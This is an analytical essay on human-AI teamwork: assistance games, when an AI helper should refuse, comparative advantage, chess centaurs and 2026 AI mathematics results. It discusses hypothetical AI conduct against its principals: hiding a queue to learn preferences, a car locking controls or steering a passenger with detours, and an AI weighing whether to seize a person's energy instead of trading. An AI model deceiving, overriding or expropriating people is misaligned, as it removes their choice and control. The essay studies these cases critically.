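Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer either of two cafés. A visit to their favourite is worth 10 and a visit to the other is worth 6. A queue at café A lowers its value by 5 today. If the person sees the queue and thinks only about today, they will go to café B whichever they prefer, and the helper learns nothing. If the helper hides the queue, the person goes to their favourite. They lose 1 point if they prefer café A, or 0.5 on average, but the helper now knows where to book a table for tomorrow, which raises tomorrow's expected value from 8 to 10.

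Asking the person which café they prefer would gain the same 2 points without losing anything today. A person who thought ahead could also join the queue at café A to show the helper what they like. The reason for hiding the queue therefore depends on poor communication, and it would disappear in this case if the helper had a good way to ask questions.

### When should a helper refuse?

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to cross the road if a car is coming. This is known as intelligent disobedience. Reuth Mirsky, the first author of the survey of ad hoc teamwork, has argued that AI teammates should be able to do this too.

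The simplest case for refusing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the instruction is a mistake, L the loss from following a mistaken instruction, and C the loss from refusing a correct one. Refusing is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If being hit by a car is 10,000 times as bad as waiting at the kerb for no reason, the dog should refuse even when there is only a 1% chance that a car is coming. At that level of risk, 99 out of 100 refusals would be wrong, which is acceptable because each mistake only causes a pause at the kerb. But the person might learn to ignore a helper that raised so many false alarms, as in Steyvers and Mayer's model of advice.

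The driver's case is less clear because a needless refusal costs about as much time as a mistaken instruction might. Suppose the car could lock the controls and force the driver to take the long road, but is no longer certain about the flood. The average times would be:

| What the car does | If the chance of a flood is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the short road, as the driver wants | 40 minutes | 56 minutes |
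| Proposes the middle road | 32.5 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Forces the long road | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

Forcing the long road is best only if the chance of a flood is above two thirds. If the chance were lower but the car wrongly estimated it at 90%, the car would lock the controls when it shouldn't.

The car may also be wrong about the goal. Perhaps the driver wants the short road because a child is waiting at a school along the way. More accurate flood reports wouldn't correct the car's mistake. A guide dog mostly avoids this problem because it leaves the destination to the person and refuses only over dangers that it can see and the person can't.

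Çelikok and colleagues therefore insist that the machine should never take an option away from the person. It may propose something else, but the person can always overrule it. A guide dog's refusal fits this rule, since the owner can let go of the harness and walk on, but locking the car's controls doesn't. The rule gives less protection when overruling the machine is very difficult. In their model, people accept any action whose expected loss is smaller than the trouble of taking over, so making it hard enough to take over has much the same effect as locking the controls.

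Even a helper that takes no options away can steer people in ways they might object to. In an example from the same paper, a person who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car for a ride to a vegan restaurant. The direct route passes a doughnut shop, where they would take over the driving, stop for a doughnut and regret it. A car that predicts this can make a short detour. The person did ask for help with eating healthily, but taking over at the shop could also mean they had simply changed their mind about lunch, and the car can't tell which from that action alone.

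The same uncertainty affects how a helper learns from corrections. Suppose the Minecraft assistant is 80% sure that a wall should be four blocks high and 20% sure that it should be three. It builds four, and the person breaks the top block. The person would do this half the time if the wall should be three blocks high, but only by mistake if it should be four.

If the assistant thinks such mistakes happen 2% of the time, it will now be 86% sure that the wall should be three blocks high. If it thinks they happen 20% of the time, it will be only 38% sure and will put the block back. The less competent it thinks its partner is, the less it learns from being corrected. If the person breaks the block again, an assistant that assumes the 20% rate will become 61% sure, but the person can make this second correction only if the assistant has left them able to break the block.

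## Would a far more capable AI still gain from working with people?

The helpers in assistance games need a person because only the person knows the goal. An AI that also knew the goal and did every part of the work better could still gain from a human partner, because it cannot spend the same hour on two jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage.

### The value of a slow partner

Suppose a team needs two products, A and B. In an hour, the AI can make 100 units of A or 50 of B, and the person can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B. The AI is better at both. But it gives up two units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the team needs two units of B this hour, it has three ways to get them:

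| Who does what | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes both products, and the person is idle | 96 | 2 |
| The AI makes both products, and the person makes A | 97 | 2 |
| The AI makes A, and the person makes B | 100 | 2 |

The person's two units of B save the AI four units of A, compared with leaving the person idle.

The AI can make four units of A in only 2.4 minutes. If it spends longer than that each hour instructing the person and checking their work, the team would make more with the person idle. Mistakes can also cancel the gain. If one in ten of the person's units is faulty and each fault loses the team 20 units of A, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units an hour.

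Training can still be worthwhile if the partnership lasts. An AI that spends an hour teaching the person to make B without supervision gets that hour back after 25 hours of the person's work, since 60 / 2.4 = 25.

If the AI became ten times faster at both products, the person would still save it four units of A an hour, but the AI could now make those in about 14 seconds. The AI would still gain from working with the person if it could also instruct and check ten times faster. This is plausible for writing instructions, but not if the AI has to watch the person work and can do nothing else.

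### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would bother to trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, carrying adhesive to a crack or chasing other insects off crops, so uselessness isn't the reason humans don't trade with them.

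She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can carry about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while people charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning.

Grace argues that people can't trade with ants mainly because they can't tell the ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Even a very simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house at once, would help both sides. But an AI could explain such a deal to a person.

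One reply is that ants lack much more than language. They are physically able to clean a pipe, but they can't take on an unfamiliar job or adjust when something changes. Flexible understanding is itself a capability, and a partner without it is useless for most jobs. Grace accepts part of this. She says ants may lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep an agreement, and that being unable to communicate could count as a kind of uselessness.

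Both views are compatible with the example of A and B, where a partner who understands nothing would take forever to instruct. The practical question is how much understanding a job requires. A sheepdog understands far less than its owner, but enough to make months of training worthwhile. People understand enough for any job that an AI can describe in plain language, such as checking whether a basement is dry. When work depends on concepts people cannot follow, a more capable guide may not help, as the experiments with very weak language models showed.

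Grace's other concession, which matters more in the long run, is that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas people can't do everything ants can. She suggests that people might keep various niche uses for a while.

### What happened to horses

Horses understood people well enough to work with them for thousands of years, and then engines replaced the horses. The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer. Comparative advantage did not prevent this, because it determines who should do which job but doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on.

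Suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $10. The AI can make two units of B for 40 cents, so nobody would pay the person more than 40 cents for the hour they need to make two units. If the AI became ten times as productive at the same hourly price, the limit would fall to 4 cents, even though the person's comparative advantage in B would be unchanged.

A wage of 40 cents is low, but A would be cheap too. At $10 for 100 units, 40 cents buys four units of A, while the person could make only one alone. If the wage fell to 4 cents and A cost a tenth as much, the wage would still buy four units. But four units may not be enough to live on. AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy, which would make food more expensive while A became cheaper.

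The possible answers to this objection don't come from the theorem. People could live on taxes on AI companies, or on shares in them. Some customers will also pay extra for a human musician or companion. In a team with one shared reward, wages don't affect who should do what, so a low wage is no reason to leave the person out.

### Taking instead of trading

Horses also never agreed to the arrangement. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory assumes both sides own themselves and can choose to be left alone. In the example from David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who made the theory famous, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If England makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one for one, England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10 compared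 with each making one unit of both.

England and Portugal both benefit from trade because either could refuse it and make its own cloth and wine. In the essay's next scenario, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would be better off only if he wanted them to be.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows why an AI could be tempted to take a person's resources instead of trading. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

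According to the essay, an AI facing a person who makes 100 videos a day would try to take the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, if only that day mattered. The trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while taking the person's energy would gain it a million. If a failed attempt ended the trade, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above about one in 1,000. If failure also lost the AI a million joules, the chance would have to be slightly above 50%.

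Laws and defences can therefore make trade the better choice, but comparative advantage adds almost nothing to that protection. The essay similarly concludes that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if they already have guarantees. Taking instead of trading can also destroy part of what makes a partner valuable. The essay gives this as one reason countries rarely gain by invading each other, since most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure. This potential loss deters an AI only while it needs what the people can do.

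The objection is weaker if the AI shares the person's reward, as in a Dec-POMDP, because it then gains nothing by taking what the person needs. We can't determine from calculations about hamburgers whether a particular AI shares that reward.

### People and chess engines

Chess players have worked with engines since before the engines clearly outplayed them. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The engines seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

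In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs. Kasparov attributed their success to how they directed the programs and compared the programs' suggestions.

These teams did well when engines still made mistakes that a person could notice. Suppose a person corrects half of an engine's mistakes but also replaces one in 200 of its good moves with a bad one. Over 10,000 moves, the results depend on how often the engine goes wrong:

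| Engine's mistakes | Total | Corrected by the person | Good moves spoiled by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move in 20 | 500 | 250 | About 48 |
| 1 move in 1,000 | 10 | 5 | About 50 |

The person is equally good at chess in both rows, but with the better engine they add ten mistakes for each one they correct. They could avoid this by overruling the engine less often, but then they would contribute less. The same problem arises when people advise each other or take advice from AI.

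In official correspondence chess, players may use engines and have days to think about each move. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. A player can choose the opening and decide which lines the engine should analyse overnight, but the opponent's engine will usually find a defence. This leaves very little room for a person to improve the result, though the draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since nobody can beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Researchers have rarely compared these teams with the same engine playing alone, so the size of any remaining contribution is unknown.

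### One prompt or a mathematician's guidance

AI systems have only recently begun to solve major open problems in mathematics, and the amount of human help has varied widely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems by an unreleased model. The company said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

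The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. There were about 11 attempts for each success, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost between $1,100 and $11,000. A mathematician's help would have to be quite productive to be worth more than the extra attempts the same money could buy.

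Google DeepMind's result of December 2026 involved much more guidance. It concerns number systems in which a number may have several factorisations into primes. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for one family of these systems, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements that give the identity when combined with themselves five times. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved this with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

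A Chinese technology outlet describes how the work went in 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026):

1. Cogentic greatly improved an upper bound on the average that had stood for 26 years.
2. It then proved that the average is bounded at all, which nobody had done before.
3. The research team pushed it to look for the exact value. It first proved that the average is greater than 1, and then that it is exactly 2.
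4. Pagano studied the proof, worked out its central idea and turned it into a general method for every odd prime, not just 5.
5. He gave this method back to the agents, which used it to prove further results, including a new proof of a theorem from 1971.

Pagano's largest contribution therefore seems to have come after the main proof. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) similarly reports that the system made the initial discovery and the later advances under his guidance.

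### Why neither case measures the human contribution

OpenAI and DeepMind used different systems on different problems, so comparing OpenAI's manuscripts, as AI working alone, with DeepMind's papers, as a human-AI team, doesn't show what difference Pagano made. Nobody has reported giving Cogentic the same problem without Pagano, so we don't know whether it would have progressed from a bound to the exact value, or found the general method, by itself.

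*Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the same system produced six papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt. The system can clearly do important work without guidance, but those papers also addressed different problems.

A result obtained from a single prompt can also depend on a lot of human work. Someone chose the 4,000 problems and wrote the prompts, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company didn't explain its procedure, such as whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. InfoQ (2026) reports that in an earlier test with ten problems, OpenAI staff evaluated several attempts and selected the best. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi,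 reports that people used the model to prepare the manuscripts for another ten results.

People still had work to do after the release. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. About 42% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of Lean proofs, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's. Some of the Lean proofs appeared to cover only part of a paper's result, or a weaker version of it.

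In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose grading results by how autonomously the AI worked and publishing a card that records what the people and the AI each did. Such records would make cases easier to compare, but they can't show what would have happened without the person. To find that out, researchers would need to give one system a set of problems and choose at random which ones a mathematician helps with. The set would have to be large because successes are rare. If the system solved 9 of 100 problems alone and 15 of another 100 with help, the difference could easily be chance.

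### Skill and position

People can contribute through **skill**, such as finding a better chess move, or through **position**, such as holding the phone. Improvements in AI affect these contributions differently. A contribution is one of skill if the AI would still need the person after getting the same access, authority and information. Otherwise, it is one of position. Pagano's general method was a contribution of skill. In the phone-support tasks, the customer contributed mainly through position, since a model did better when it controlled the phone itself.

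| Source of the contribution | Example | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | A customer reseats a SIM card | A robot, or a phone without a removable card |
| Legal authority | A doctor signs a prescription | A change in the law |
| Private information | A patient knows whether they took a tablet | The patient's answer, or a sensor in the box |

Some people contribute both skill and independence. For example, a mathematician who checks a Lean statement written by an AI needs skill, but is also useful because a second copy of the AI might repeat its mistake.

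The 2.4-minute limit doesn't apply to contributions that depend on position. It came from the time the AI would need to make two units of B itself, but an AI without a body can't reseat a SIM card in any amount of time. Even if it spent ten minutes guiding the customer through a one-minute job, the team would still gain a working phone.

A person may stay involved because their position lets them do things the AI can't, but that doesn't ensure they improve the result. The law presumably requires a doctor to sign prescriptions so that the doctor will judge each one, but a doctor who signs everything the AI suggests provides only the authority. Refusing some prescriptions won't help either if the doctor can't tell good ones from bad ones.

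A person may need to provide private information only once. After the patient has mentioned the tablet, the AI knows about it too. It is harder for people to tell the AI their goals, because they may not know what they want until they see the options, and may change their minds afterwards.
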